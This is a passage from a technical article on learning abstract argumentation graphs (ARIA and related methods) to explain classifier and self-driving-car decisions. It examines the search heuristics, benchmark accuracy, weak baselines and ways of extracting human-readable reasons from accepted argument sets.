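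Alcaraz and colleagues instead add nodes for absent facts, which they call n-arguments. An n-argument is in the contextual graph exactly when its fact does not hold. In their example, C stands for the absence of a and D for the absence of b.

They then print a solution with six attacks: λ attacks τ, A attacks λ, B attacks A, C attacks B, C attacks λ and D attacks C. The solution's list of arguments omits D, even though D attacks C. Alcaraz's 2026 thesis repeats the example with only four attacks: λ attacks τ, A attacks λ, B attacks A and C attacks B. Neither publication includes a truth table, so we made the one below as our own check. The table also includes a graph without n-arguments, in which A and B attack each other and both attack λ.

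| Facts that hold | Should τ be accepted? | 2025 attacks, D included | 2025 attacks, D left out | 2026 attacks | A and B attack each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| only a | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| only b | yes | yes | yes | no (wrong) | yes |
| both | no | no | no | no | no |
| neither | no | no | yes (wrong) | no | no |

The 2025 solution is correct if we include D, so the omission is probably a slip. Without D, nothing attacks C when neither fact holds, so C defeats λ and the target is wrongly accepted. The attack from C on B is unnecessary, because B attacks only A, and A is never present together with C. With the remaining five attacks, A counts in favor of the action unless B defeats it, and C counts in favor of the action unless D defeats it.

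The shorter solution of 2026 fails when only b holds. C and B are then present, but C can only attack B. Nothing attacks λ, so the target τ is not accepted. This graph represents "a and not b". It satisfies the thesis's symbolic condition, which requires only that exactly one of the two facts holds whenever τ is accepted, but so would a graph that never accepted τ. The accompanying text also requires τ to be accepted when only b holds, and the four attacks don't meet that requirement.

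The graph with mutual attack gives the right verdict in all four cases without any n-arguments. When both facts hold, A and B block each other, as the two Nixon arguments do, so none of A, B, λ and τ enters the grounded extension. The target is undecided rather than rejected, but ARIA's test depends only on whether it is in the extension.

ARIA would never find this graph, because it forbids mutual attacks to avoid cycles. Alcaraz advises preferred extensions for graphs with cycles, but they would make things worse here. When both facts are present, the preferred extensions are {A, τ} and {B, τ}. Both contain the target τ, so the verdict would be that the light is on when both switches are up.

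### How much the limit matters

Alcaraz and colleagues recommend against using n-arguments in ARIA, because these did not clearly improve accuracy on their test datasets and usually made the search take more than three times as long. They believe that datasets usually have enough attributes and values to make the extra expressive power unnecessary.

One reason to think they are right is that in many datasets, a feature that lacks one value must have another. If the file records both switches as "up" or "down", then "first switch = down" can replace C, since it is already an ordinary node. Alcaraz and colleagues left n-arguments out of their test on congressional voting records because the data already contained every argument with its negation.

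An attribute with three values takes more nodes, because "not medium" has to be split into two nodes, "low" and "high", each with its own copies of the arrows. If a and b are values of two such attributes, the rule "exactly one of a and b" needs nine attacks instead of five. The graph can still express the rule, but it is harder to read. The limit is most serious when a file records only what was present, such as a list of the objects a camera detected.

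The limit comes from ARIA's restrictions on its graphs rather than from argumentation itself. Gabbay shows in *Dung's Argumentation is Essentially Equivalent to Classical Propositional Logic* that the attack relation corresponds to a logical connective called the Peirce–Quine dagger. *Theory of Semi-Instantiation in Abstract Argumentation* (2015) defines "x dagger y" as "not x and not y". This fits how attacks work in a graph without cycles, where an argument is accepted exactly when none of its attackers is accepted. Since the dagger can generate "not", "and", "or" and "if … then", a graph with enough suitable nodes can express any rule that ordinary propositional logic can.

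Building complex rules out of the dagger requires intermediate nodes that correspond to no fact. ARIA has only one, λ, which can attack only the target, τ. With three more such nodes and fewer restrictions on attacks, A and B alone would be enough for the stair light. Suppose A attacks a new node, N, and B attacks another, M, so that N is accepted when a is absent and M when b is absent. Both N and M attack a third new node, Q, which is therefore accepted only when both facts hold. If Q attacks τ, and A and B both attack λ as before, τ is accepted if and only if exactly one of the two facts holds.

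This graph has no cycles and needs no n-arguments, but a reader would have to work out what N, M and Q stand for. In ARIA's own graphs, the reader can look up every node in the record of the situation, except τ and λ.

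## Learning the argument graph from recorded decisions

To find the universal graph, ARIA starts from a graph containing only the target τ. It adds one attack at a time and counts how many recorded decisions each new graph gets wrong.

### From the file to the possible attacks

The program creates a node for every attribute value in the file and adds τ and λ. The braking rule has three attributes with two values each, so the full set, A, has eight nodes. It includes "no pedestrian", "no barrier" and "long gap", which the hand-drawn graph did not need.

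A numerical attribute could produce a separate node for every value, so the program divides its range into intervals. In an example from Alcaraz and colleagues, an attribute from 0 to 10 is split into 0–2, 2.1–4 and so on. In his thesis tests, Alcaraz used six intervals per attribute, apparently even for the sex of heart patients, where at least four of the six nodes would be unused.

Such cuts are made without using the decisions. Suppose a car brakes when the gap is under 12 metres, but the intervals run from 0 to 10 and from 10 to 20. Gaps of 11 and 13 metres then share a node, so if nothing else differs, no graph can give the correct decision for both. *A Novel Integration of Data-Driven Rule Generation and Computational Argumentation for Enhanced* (Rizzo, Verda and colleagues, 2024) uses a rule learner that reduces this problem by choosing cut-off points that separate records with different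 labels. Alcaraz and colleagues list better intervals as future work.

The program stores the attacks in a square matrix with a row and a column for each node. An entry is 1 if the row's node attacks the column's node, 0 if it does not, and −1 if ARIA forbids the attack. It forbids:

- an attack by a node on itself;
- an attack on a node that already attacks the attacker;
- any attack by τ, and any attack by λ except the one on τ;
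- an attack between two values of the same attribute, unless the attribute can have several values at once.

(The published list bars λ from attacking anything, but λ would then have no function, so its attack on τ must be an exception.)

In the braking example, these rules exclude 27 of the 64 entries from the start and leave 37 possible attacks. With the 80 nodes that Alcaraz counts for the heart disease data, they leave 5,773 possible attacks. The rules prevent cycles of one or two nodes, but three facts from different attributes could still attack one another in a cycle.

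### How the search ranks graphs

Two graphs are neighbours if they differ by one attack. The program adds an attack only if the result contains a path of arrows from the attacker to τ, because an unconnected attack could not affect the verdict. To evaluate a graph, it computes the verdict for each record from the contextual graph and compares it with the recorded decision. It then calculates a score, which should be as low as possible:

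h(x) = number of wrong predictions + number of attacks in x / |A|²

The fraction is always less than 1 because a graph always has fewer than |A|² attacks. One wrong prediction therefore outweighs any number of attacks, and the number of attacks matters only when two graphs make equally many errors.

Suppose the file contains each of the eight braking situations once. The car brakes in five of them. A graph with only τ always predicts braking, so it is wrong in the other three. The search could then continue as follows.

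| Graph | Wrong predictions | Attacks | h |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ alone | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| add "long gap" attacks τ | 1 | 1 | 1 + 1/64 ≈ 1.016 |
| add "pedestrian" attacks "long gap" | 1 | 2 | 1 + 2/64 ≈ 1.031 |
| add "barrier" attacks "pedestrian" | 0 | 3 | 3/64 ≈ 0.047 |
| for comparison: the hand-drawn graph | 0 | 4 | 4/64 ≈ 0.063 |

With the first attack, the graph makes only one error, on the unprotected pedestrian with a long gap. The second attack corrects this case but introduces an error when there is also a barrier, which the third attack corrects. The search then stops because every prediction is right. Otherwise, it would continue until it reached a fixed number of iterations or had no graphs left to try, and then return the most accurate graph it had tried.

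The learned graph has a better score than the hand-drawn one, but it can be a worse explanation. In the learned graph, braking is the default and a long gap is the reason not to brake. When the gap is short, the cut deletes "long gap", so nothing attacks τ and the graph correctly predicts braking. But it has no node for the short gap, which is the reason the car braked. The score does not reflect this because it counts only errors and arrows.

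ARIA might not return this graph, because Alcaraz and colleagues leave unclear where the search starts. They say that it starts with τ alone, but also that λ belongs to every contextual graph. If the program includes the attack from λ to τ from the start, not braking is the default, and the search would end with a graph of four attacks, like the hand-drawn one.

### What the search can miss

ARIA takes its name from A*, a search method used in route planning. A* ranks each partial route by the distance covered so far plus an estimate of the distance left. If the estimate is never too high, A* finds a shortest route. The published version of ARIA ranks graphs by h alone, with no separate term for the length of the path.

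Each step adds one attack, so the attack count can be read as this cost and the number of errors as the estimate. The estimate is then much too high. After the first attack in the braking example, the remaining error counts as 1, although the two attacks that remove it add only 2/64 to the cost. The guarantee of A* therefore does not apply, and ARIA can return a graph that is larger or less accurate than the best one.

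To save time, ARIA also abandons a branch if the latest attack had no effect on the correctness of the predictions. It is unclear whether this refers to the number of correct predictions or to each prediction separately. For example, the attack from "pedestrian" to "long gap" changes two predictions but still leaves seven of the eight correct. A program that compared only totals would abandon that branch and have to reach a correct graph through another branch.

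Comparing each prediction is safer, but it can still discard attacks that help only in combination. Suppose "long gap" and "barrier" both attack τ, and the car also has an emergency signal that makes it brake regardless. If both facts hold in every record with the signal, adding an attack from the signal on one of them changes no prediction, because the other still attacks τ. Attacking both would defend τ, but the program discards the first attack before adding the second. It can find this graph only if it adds one of the signal's attacks before both facts attack τ.

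The published tests further restricted the search by limiting it to 100 iterations. In each iteration, the program takes one graph and generates its neighbours. Once a heart disease graph contains λ and ten facts, more than 800 different attacks could be added next. The final graphs for these data averaged about 25 attacks, which take at least 25 iterations to add, so the program could explore few alternatives.

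### A variant with support

Alcaraz's thesis adds a bipolar variant of ARIA, in which a matrix entry of 2 means that one node supports another. The supports produce two further kinds of attack:

- In a supported attack, a supports b and b attacks c, so a counts as attacking c.
- In an indirect attack, a attacks b and b supports c, so a again counts as attacking c.

In both cases, the support can pass through a chain of arguments. The thesis defines the grounded extension as before, except that an argument must now be defended against all these kinds of attack.

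The program, however, uses a labelling procedure that treats support differently:

1. Label each node OUT if it is not among the facts and UNDEC (undecided) if it is. The nodes τ and λ have to count as facts here.
2. Find an undecided node whose attackers are all OUT, and label it IN.
3. Label the nodes that it attacks OUT, unless they already have an accepted supporter. Label the nodes that it supports SUP (supported), whatever attacks them.
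4. Apply step 3 to each newly supported node as well, and return to step 2 until no node qualifies. The extension consists of all nodes labelled IN or SUP.

Suppose "short gap" supports τ, "barrier" attacks τ, and both facts hold. The procedure labels both facts IN and τ SUP, so the verdict is that the car brakes. The definition gives the opposite verdict, because τ stays out when nothing attacks "barrier". As printed, the procedure would also accept a fact that does not hold if an accepted node supports it, unless the program has already deleted such facts.

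### Accuracy on public datasets

Alcaraz and colleagues tested ARIA on three public datasets in 2025, and the thesis added three more. For each test, they trained ARIA for 100 iterations on 70 per cent of the records and measured its accuracy on the other 30 per cent. They repeated this ten times. The 2025 paper compares ARIA with C4.5, a standard program for learning decision trees. The thesis compares it with a support vector machine (SVM), which places a boundary between the classes as far as possible from the nearest cases.

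The task for the voting data is to predict a politician's party from 16 votes. For the breast cancer, heart disease and thyroid data, it is to predict a diagnosis. Alcaraz turned the iris and wine data into yes-or-no tasks, where the answer is whether a record belongs to one particular class. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent and the standard deviation over the ten runs.

| Dataset | Records | C4.5 | SVM | ARIA | ARIA with n-arguments | Bipolar ARIA |
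|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting | 435 | 94.3 ± 2.4 | 95.6 ± 1.5 | 95.7 ± 1.9 | – | 95.9 ± 3.2 |
| Breast cancer | 699 | 93.5 ± 1.5 | 95.1 ± 0.9 | 94.4 ± 1.2 | 95.6 ± 1.4 | 94.3 ± 1.4 |
| Heart disease | 303 | 60.9 ± 3.7 | 57.8 ± 2.4 | 79.3 ± 3.0 | 78.7 ± 2.4 | 70.7 ± 12.5 |
| Iris | 150 | – | 96.0 ± 2.6 | 93.3 ± 1.5 | 90.9 ± 3.6 | 93.5 ± 2.6 |
| Wine | 178 | – | 99.1 ± 1.2 | 91.7 ± 6.4 | 92.4 ± 5.7 | 96.7 ± 7.1 |
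| Thyroid | 383 | – | 93.5 ± 1.8 | 94.3 ± 0.5 | 93.1 ± 1.7 | 97.0 ± 3.3 |

On the voting and breast cancer data, ARIA's lead over C4.5 is about two records in each test set. Over all six datasets, ARIA averages 91.5 per cent and the SVM 89.5, but this lead comes entirely from the heart disease dataset. On the other five, the SVM averages 95.9 per cent, bipolar ARIA 95.5 and plain ARIA 93.9.

The bipolar variant's results varied most between runs on the heart disease data. Alcaraz attributes its poor result there mainly to overfitting, because accuracy on the test records fell after a certain number of iterations. The search doesn't prevent this, because its score and stopping rule depend only on the training records. Setting aside some of those records to decide when to stop might help.

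The graphs are small, averaging about 10 attacks for the voting and breast cancer data and 25 for heart disease. Alcaraz and colleagues contrast this with other rule learners, which they say usually need more than a hundred rules on data such as the heart disease set. The counts are not quite comparable, because an attack, unlike a rule, has to be read together with the rest of the graph.

In the 2025 tests, plain ARIA took at most three minutes per dataset on an eight-core computer. The version with n-arguments was much slower, and the bipolar variant sometimes took three times as long as that version.

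### The doubtful baselines on heart disease

The heart disease result is the only one that makes ARIA look much better than an established method, so it matters whether the baseline results are believable. Each test set had about 91 patients. ARIA classified about 72 of them correctly, C4.5 about 55 and the SVM about 53. Always guessing the more common of the two classes would get at least half right, so C4.5 and the SVM did little better than this minimum on data in which ARIA found a useful pattern.

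C4.5 could in principle have represented the same pattern. Dondio (2021), in *Towards Argumentative Decision Graphs*, points out that an argument graph over feature values can always be converted into a decision tree with the same outputs, if necessary by giving every possible input its own path. C4.5 might not find that tree, but in Dondio's tests it was more accurate than a program that learned argument graphs on bank data (82 against 75 per cent) and car data (94 against 88), and about as accurate on census data (84 against 83).

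The baselines may have scored lower because they had a harder task. The public heart disease file grades the disease from 0 to 4, and predicting the exact grade is harder than predicting whether the patient is ill. Alcaraz and colleagues describe the task as a yes-or-no question, but neither publication gives the baselines' settings or the score for always guessing the more common class. Until somebody repeats the comparison, it is reasonable to believe that ARIA can learn from these data, but not that it beats C4.5 or an SVM by about 20 percentage points.

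### Labels from the world and labels from a black box

A more basic limitation is that the labels in all six datasets are party memberships, diagnoses, plant species and wine types, not the decisions of a black box. The table therefore reports accuracy, not how often ARIA's graph would agree with a system it was supposed to explain. Alcaraz and colleagues acknowledge that these datasets do not reflect how an agent makes decisions. They also recorded 600 decisions of a blackjack-playing agent, but inspected the resulting graph without reporting a score for it.

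Imitating a black box could be easier than predicting a diagnosis. Two patients with the same recorded attributes may have different diagnoses, whereas many black boxes always give the same output for the same input. For this reason, Alcaraz and colleagues think resistance to noise matters little for ARIA. But a black box may follow a rule too complicated to express with 25 attacks, or use a feature that the file does not contain. So high accuracy on medical records is weak evidence of high fidelity to a black box.

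In *A Global Model-Agnostic XAI method for the Automatic Formation of an Abstract*, Vilone and Longo learned a graph from a black box's outputs. They trained neural networks on five public datasets and grouped the records by the class each network predicted. Within each group, they used a clustering program to find dense regions of similar records. They turned each region into a rule, such as "if the age is between 30 and 40 and the income is between 20,000 and 25,000, then class Q", with limits wide enough to include every record in the region.

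Each rule is an argument, and two rules conflict if they overlap but predict different classes. If one lies entirely inside the other, the inner rule attacks the outer one as an exception. Otherwise they attack each other. The strength of an attack is the share of records in the overlap that the network assigns to the attacker's class. If the network assigns 20 of these records to class Q and 30 to class S, the rule for Q attacks with strength 0.4 and the rule for S with strength 0.6. Vilone and Longo keep only attacks with a strength of at least 0.55, so they would drop both attacks if the split were 20 to 21.

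To predict the network's output for a record, the program ranks the rules that apply to that record. A rule ranks higher if it has fewer or weaker attackers, and the top rule determines the prediction. Vilone and Longo compared the result with C4.5 trees for the same networks.

| Dataset | Fidelity of argument graph | Fidelity of C4.5 tree | Rules in argument graph | Rules in C4.5 tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
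| Income | 81% | 99% | 294 | 4,064 |
| Manuscript copyists | 52% | 59% | 139 | 1,614 |
| Credit card default | 80% | 99% | 491 | 686 |
| Hotel bookings | 52% | 97% | 151 | 6,041 |
| Online shopping | 100% | 100% | 108 | 52 |

The argument graphs usually have far fewer rules than the trees, but most of them imitate the network less well. For hotel bookings, the graph gives the wrong output almost half the time, so it could not justify those decisions if it had to pass ARIA's comparison with the black box. The tree agrees with the network 97 per cent of the time, but it has 6,041 rules, too many for anyone to read. The rule that applies to a particular booking has about 16 conditions on average, so a person might still read that one.

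### Other ways to find the attacks

Dondio's method is the closest to ARIA. For each feature value, it considers one argument for each of the two possible outputs and one without a conclusion. It repeatedly adds the argument that improves performance most, choosing the direction of its attacks to fit the data, and stops when no addition improves performance. Two arguments may attack each other. If such mutual attacks leave the predictive arguments undecided, or if no predictive argument is accepted, the graph gives no prediction.

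In Dondio's example, wind is a reason for Paul to go surfing, sun is a reason to go fishing, and a sore knee attacks the argument for surfing. The graph predicts Paul's activity correctly on five of ten Sundays and abstains on the others. When explaining a black box, abstaining is better than giving a wrong verdict, but the person who asked still gets no explanation.

On the car data, Dondio's graph had 8 arguments and 11 attacks, but on the census data it had 21 arguments and 78 attacks. Dondio therefore suggests a penalty that makes the program trade some accuracy for simplicity. ARIA's tie-break is too weak to do this, which helps in the braking example. If each attack counted as much as one error, ARIA would choose the graph whose only attack is from "long gap" to τ, even though that graph ignores the unprotected pedestrian.

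A program can also avoid the search by learning a decision tree and converting it into an argument graph. *A novel structured argumentation framework for improved explainability of classification tasks* describes a procedure that turns each branch ending in a prediction into an argument for that prediction. The other branches become arguments without a conclusion, which attack arguments on paths that they rule out. The graph has the same outputs as the tree. After further simplification, the census graphs had on average 8 or 9 arguments and 6 to 8 attacks, and were about as accurate as Dondio's much larger graph.

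The simplification works partly by moving conflicts inside the arguments. For example, it can replace "pedestrian" and the "barrier" argument that attacks it with a single argument, "pedestrian and no barrier". The verdict stays the same and the graph has one fewer arrow, but when there is a barrier, the graph no longer shows that the pedestrian was a reason to brake and that the barrier defeated it.

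Rizzo and colleagues start from if-then rules instead of a tree. Several rules with different conclusions can apply to the same record, and the usual way to resolve this is to add up weights based on how general and how precise each rule is. They instead treat the rules as arguments that attack one another, and report results comparable to those of the weighted rules.

*XARF* (Sanches, Possebom and Aylon) also begins with rules, which a program extracts from combinations of values that often occur together. Four fixed principles then determine the attacks. For example, two rules attack each other if they have the same premise but opposite conclusions. Three of the four principles produce mutual attacks, and the grounded extension gave almost no usable results, so *XARF* uses preferred extensions. This problem supports ARIA's ban on mutual attacks, even though the ban makes some rules harder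 to express.

XARF learns its rules from the dataset and uses the black box's prediction only to select among them. It gives a score of zero to any argument that contains a class other than the predicted one. In an example with sun, wind and a healthy knee, seven classifiers predict surfing, and XARF selects the argument that wind and a healthy knee lead to surfing. Sanches and colleagues note that if a classifier had predicted fishing for the same input, XARF would have given the sun as the reason. XARF can therefore give a reason for either prediction, but it doesn't show that the classifier used that reason.

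## Turning the graph into a reason for acting or not acting

When the contextual graph and the black box agree, ARIA has a usable verdict, for example that the target "brake" is in the grounded extension. But this verdict doesn't tell a passenger why the car braked. Borg and Bex (2024) point out in *Minimality, necessity and sufficiency for argumentation and explanation* that "because it belongs to an accepted set" only shows how the definitions lead to the verdict. To give a reason, we have to find out which facts in the graph produced the verdict.

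### Why the accepted set is not a reason

The whole grounded extension contains too much to serve as an explanation. When there is a pedestrian, a barrier and a short gap, the extension is {barrier, short gap, brake}. The barrier is in the set because nothing attacks it, but it counts against braking, since it defeats the pedestrian argument. A passenger who took the whole set as the explanation would think the car braked partly because of the barrier.

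An accepted fact can also be irrelevant to the action. In the graph that the search found for the braking rule, "pedestrian" attacks only "long gap". If the gap is short, the cut deletes "long gap", so "pedestrian" no longer has a path to the target. It is still in the grounded extension if there is no barrier.

Borg and Bex (2020), in *Good Explanations for Formal Argumentation*, call an extension a global explanation, because it covers everything that follows from the graph. They call an account of why one argument is acceptable a local explanation, and they think lay users need this simpler and more compact kind. (A contextual graph already covers only one situation, so "global" here means all the graph's conclusions about that situation.)

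### Related admissible sets and dispute trees

Alcaraz and colleagues take their remedy from Fan and Toni, who look for admissible sets about one particular argument. In Alcaraz's wording, a set S is related admissible if it is admissible and contains an argument x that S defends. The argument x is then called a topic of S, and S an explanation of x.

If "defends" has Dung's meaning, the second condition excludes only the empty set. An admissible set defends all its members, so {barrier, short gap, brake} would still count as an explanation of "brake". The condition is useful only if every member of S must help defend x, directly or through other defenders. Fan and Toni very probably mean this, because Borg and Bex define defence between single arguments in this way and obtain Fan and Toni's explanations as a special case. On this reading, {short gap, brake} is an explanation of "brake",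 but the set with the barrier is not.

Fan and Toni construct these sets with dispute trees, which resemble Caminada's discussion game. The proponent puts the topic at the root, and the opponent puts every argument that attacks it underneath. The proponent then puts one argument under each attacker that attacks it in turn, and the two continue in this way. If the proponent can answer every objection without using any of the opponent's arguments, the proponent's arguments form an explanation of the topic.

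With a pedestrian, a barrier and a short gap, the root is "brake" and the opponent's only objection is λ. If the proponent answers with "pedestrian", the opponent replies with "barrier". Nothing attacks "barrier", so this attempt fails. If the proponent answers with "short gap", the opponent has no reply. The proponent has used "brake" and "short gap", so the short gap is the reason for braking.

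A decision can have many such explanations. If ten facts each attack λ and nothing attacks them, every non-empty combination of them defends the target, so there are 1,023 related admissible sets. Alcaraz avoids choosing among them by starting from the grounded extension and keeping all the defenders in it.

### Defenders and unanswered attackers

Borg and Bex find the relevant arguments by following the arrows. An argument attacks the target, directly or indirectly, if a path with an odd number of arrows leads from it to the target. If the number is even, it defends the target. Alcaraz uses two sets based on this, for an argument A and an extension E:

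- DefBy(A, E) contains the arguments in E that defend A, directly or indirectly.
- NotDef(A, E) contains the direct and indirect attackers of A that no argument in E attacks.

The first set explains why A is accepted and the second why it is not. Borg and Bex call them Defending and NoDefAgainst. Alcaraz also includes A in both sets, but we leave it out because an argument cannot be a reason for itself.

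The first braking situation has a pedestrian, no barrier and a long gap. The path from "pedestrian" through λ to "brake" has two arrows, so the pedestrian is a defender, and DefBy is {pedestrian}.

In the second situation, there is also a barrier and the car does not brake. The grounded extension is {barrier, λ}. The path to "brake" is one arrow long from λ and three arrows long from "barrier", so both are attackers. No accepted argument attacks either of them, so NotDef is {λ, barrier}. The barrier is the meaningful part for a passenger, since λ shows only that no reason for braking survived.

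On an empty road with a long gap, NotDef is {λ} because nothing in the situation was a reason to brake. Borg and Bex also define a variant of NotDef that contains only direct attackers. It would be a poor choice for ARIA because it would give {λ} both on the empty road and behind the barrier.

The third situation has a pedestrian, a barrier and a short gap. The path from "short gap" to "brake" has two arrows, so "short gap" defends "brake". DefBy excludes the pedestrian, which also defends "brake" but is not in the grounded extension, and the barrier, which is in the extension but attacks "brake". DefBy is therefore {short gap}.

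An indirect defender can be as important as a direct one. Suppose the barrier has a gate, and a new node, "open gate", attacks "barrier". When there is a pedestrian, a barrier, an open gate and a long gap, the open gate defeats the barrier, the pedestrian defeats λ, and the car brakes. DefBy is then {pedestrian, open gate}. A list of direct defenders would include only the pedestrian, and an investigator might wonder why the car braked for somebody behind a barrier.

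Borg and Bex prove that an accepted argument has an empty explanation only if nothing attacks it, and they suggest that an application should then tell the user that no defence was necessary. This happens in the graph the search found for the braking rule, which has no node for the short gap. When the gap is short, nothing attacks the target, so DefBy is empty. A message that nothing counted against braking would be true of the graph, but the passenger would not learn from it that the gap was short.

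### Minimal, sufficient and necessary reasons

People usually prefer explanations with fewer elements, so Borg and Bex define several ways of reducing a set of defenders:

- A minimal explanation is one of the smallest that the extensions yield. "Smallest" can mean that it has the fewest members or that no other explanation is a proper subset of it.
- A set is sufficient for accepting A if its members do not attack one another and it defends both itself and A against every attacker.
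- An argument is necessary for accepting A if every admissible set that contains A also contains that argument.

The table applies these definitions to four situations in which the car brakes. "Smallest" here means that no proper subset is sufficient, and we leave out the target.

| Facts with a node in the graph | DefBy | Smallest sufficient sets | Necessary facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| pedestrian | {pedestrian} | {pedestrian} | pedestrian |
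| pedestrian, barrier, short gap | {short gap} | {short gap} | short gap |
| pedestrian, barrier, open gate | {pedestrian, open gate} | {pedestrian, open gate} | pedestrian, open gate |
| pedestrian, short gap | {pedestrian, short gap} | {pedestrian} or {short gap} | none |

The definitions all select the same facts in the first three rows. They differ in the last row, where the car has two separate reasons to brake. Each is sufficient on its own, so neither is necessary, even though both are in the grounded extension. An explanation limited to necessary facts would therefore be empty, just as changing one fact at a time found no explanation for this case earlier.

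Minimality alone does not separate the two reasons in the last row if we use the grounded extension. There is only one such extension, so there is only one explanation, {pedestrian, short gap}. To separate the reasons, we have to compare admissible sets or look for the smallest sufficient sets.

The two meanings of "smallest" can also lead to different answers. Suppose there is a pedestrian, a barrier with an open gate, and a short gap. Both {short gap} and {pedestrian, open gate} are sufficient reasons to brake, and neither contains the other. Choosing the set with the fewest members would select only the gap. The passenger would then not learn that the car would also have braked for the pedestrian, which an investigator might consider the more important reason.

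Borg and Bex give the example of an argument A that is not accepted and has two accepted attackers, B and C. Each attacker is sufficient to keep A from being accepted, so neither is necessary. But in the example of the car that doesn't brake for a pedestrian behind a barrier, the barrier is necessary for the outcome, because without it the pedestrian would defeat λ and the car would brake.

"Sufficient" has a narrower meaning here than it did when we merged local explanations into a global one, where the facts had to guarantee braking whatever else was true. In the first row of the table, {pedestrian} is sufficient only because the cut has already removed the barrier's node. A reader who takes this as a general rule will wrongly expect the car to brake for a pedestrian behind a barrier. All these definitions describe the graph. To find out which facts are sufficient for the black box, we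 have to test it.

Borg and Bex also show that two arguments can have a necessary element in common even if neither argument is necessary. In the last row, for example, both the pedestrian and the short gap might have been detected by the same front camera. The car would still have braked if only one of the two facts had been missing, but perhaps not without the camera's readings. An investigator who suspects a faulty sensor would want to know this. Borg and Bex can find such an element because their structured arguments include their premises. ARIA's nodes have no premises, so somebody would have to add the source of each fact.

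### Two crash dilemmas

Alcaraz examined the reasons from two graphs learned on Moral Machine data. In the Moral Machine experiment, people decide what a self-driving car should do when it cannot avoid an accident, choosing between two outcomes that harm different individuals. The labels are therefore people's judgements rather than a car's decisions, and the graphs can at best explain those judgements.

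The dataset has 200 records with five attributes. Three attributes, one each for people, children and animals, record whether outcome 2 would harm fewer than outcome 1, more, or the same number. The other two record whether those saved by each outcome were crossing the road legally. The target stands for choosing outcome 1, so if it is not accepted, the graph's output is outcome 2.

Alcaraz learned one graph with plain ARIA and another with the bipolar variant, whose graphs can also contain supports. Both were 98.4 per cent accurate on the same test data.

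In the first scenario, outcome 1 saves two people who were crossing legally, and outcome 2 saves five who were crossing illegally. Neither outcome is worse for children or animals. Both graphs choose outcome 1, but their reasons differ:

- plain ARIA: {legal = yes, kids = same};
- bipolar ARIA: {legal = yes}.

Alcaraz interprets the first reason to mean that some facts, such as the number of people harmed, favoured outcome 2, but that the legal crossing favoured outcome 1 and there was no difference in the number of children that could change this. In the bipolar graph, nothing can override the legal crossing, so the number of children is irrelevant.

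These could be two different moral rules, one in which the law can be overridden if more children are at risk and one in which it never can. The accuracy score does not show which rule is closer to people's judgements. To find out, one would have to look at cases in which the people saved by outcome 1 were crossing legally but outcome 2 would harm fewer children.

In the second scenario, outcome 1 is rejected in both graphs for the same reason, {legal_alt = yes}, meaning that the individuals saved by outcome 2 were crossing legally. This fact is in the grounded extension and attacks the target, and no accepted argument counters it. Alcaraz concludes that the legal crossing is a sufficient reason to spare them. The agreement between the graphs is reassuring, but it concerns a single case, and Alcaraz assessed both scenarios without testing whether other people understand the reasons in the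 same way.

### What a list of facts leaves out

A list of defenders does not show the objections they counter. In the first scenario, neither list mentions that three more people die in outcome 1, although a critic would probably raise this first. Alcaraz's interpretation includes it, but he had to get it from the graph and the facts of the case.

In the second scenario, this gap makes it hard to tell what was decided. In Alcaraz's description, outcome 2 saves two more children, but his table of facts contains "kids = more", which he defines to mean that outcome 2 harms more children. If the description is right, the number of children saved and the law both favoured outcome 2, and the choice was easy, but if the table is right, the law prevailed over the lives of children. The reason {legal_alt = yes} is the same in both cases.

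A list also does not show how a fact defends the target. The fact may attack λ, in which case other facts can still block the action, or it may support the target, which decides the outcome in the bipolar program. "Legal = yes" looks the same in both cases. Alcaraz considers this a limitation of the bipolar explanations. His definition of defence for bipolar graphs does not resolve it, because it covers a fact that supports one of the target's defenders but does not mention a fact that supports the target directly.

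Someone who turns the extracted set into a sentence has to restore the missing relations, and can easily restore the wrong ones. From the set for the car graded "very good", Alcaraz concludes that the grade depends mainly on the price, and on luggage space if there are at least five seats. Nothing in the set makes the price more important than the rest or connects the seats to luggage space. When he read the graph itself, he connected the seats to the number of doors.

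### From the list to a sentence

Borg and Bex use sentence patterns that preserve some of these relations. For example, A is accepted because C defends it against B, or A is not accepted because B and C attack it and are both accepted. For ARIA, we can extend these patterns so that a lay reader doesn't need to know what λ or an extension is:

1. If the target is accepted, start with the accepted facts that attack λ, since these are the reasons for the action. Add any accepted fact that protected one of them, and mention the objection it answered.
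2. If the target is not accepted, name the accepted facts that attack it directly. If λ is accepted, mention each reason for the action that was present and what defeated it. If there was no such reason, state that nothing called for the action.
3. Mention other facts that were present but defeated, if the reader is likely to ask about them.
4. Look in the universal graph for facts that would have defeated the reason but did not hold here, and mention the important ones.

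The fourth step is necessary because the contextual graph has no node for an absent fact. In the first braking situation, DefBy contains only the pedestrian, but the universal graph shows that a barrier would have defeated this reason, so the sentence can also mention that there was no barrier.

| Situation | Extracted set | Sentence |
|---|---|---|
| pedestrian, no barrier, long gap | {pedestrian} | The car braked because a pedestrian was ahead and there was no barrier in between. |
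| pedestrian, barrier, long gap | {λ, barrier} | The car did not brake for the pedestrian because there was a barrier in between, and nothing else called for braking. |
| pedestrian, barrier, short gap | {short gap} | The car braked because the gap to the car in front was short. It would not have braked for the pedestrian alone, who was behind a barrier. |
| pedestrian, no barrier, short gap | {pedestrian, short gap} | The car had two reasons to brake, an unprotected pedestrian and a short gap, and either would have been enough. |
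| no pedestrian, no barrier, long gap | {λ} | The car did not brake because nothing called for it. |

These sentences are longer than the sets, which conflicts with the preference for short explanations. One solution is to give the main reason first and the rest only if someone asks. A passenger may be satisfied with "the gap was short", but an investigator will want to know about the pedestrian.

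For a bipolar graph, the sentence must also show whether anything could have outweighed the reason. In the first crash dilemma, the plain graph's reason could be written as "Outcome 1, although it costs more lives, because the people it saves were crossing legally and the same number of children would be harmed either way." The bipolar graph's reason could be written as "Outcome 1, because the people it saves were crossing legally, and no other fact could have changed that." Someone who believes children's lives should come before traffic rules would immediately object to the second sentence, but could have accepted {legal = yes} without noticing the problem.

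## Explaining a decision by arguing from past cases

Lawyers often defend a decision by citing an earlier one, and the other side may reply with a case that had an extra circumstance and ended differently. Abstract argumentation for case-based reasoning (AA-CBR) represents this exchange as a graph. Each argument in the graph is a whole past decision rather than a single fact, and the program completes the graph again for each new situation. The method began in law, and according to *Monotonicity and Noise-Tolerance in Case-Based Reasoning with Abstract Argumentation (with Appendix)* (2021), versions of it have helped predict and explain whether bills pass the UK Parliament.

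### From past cases to an outcome

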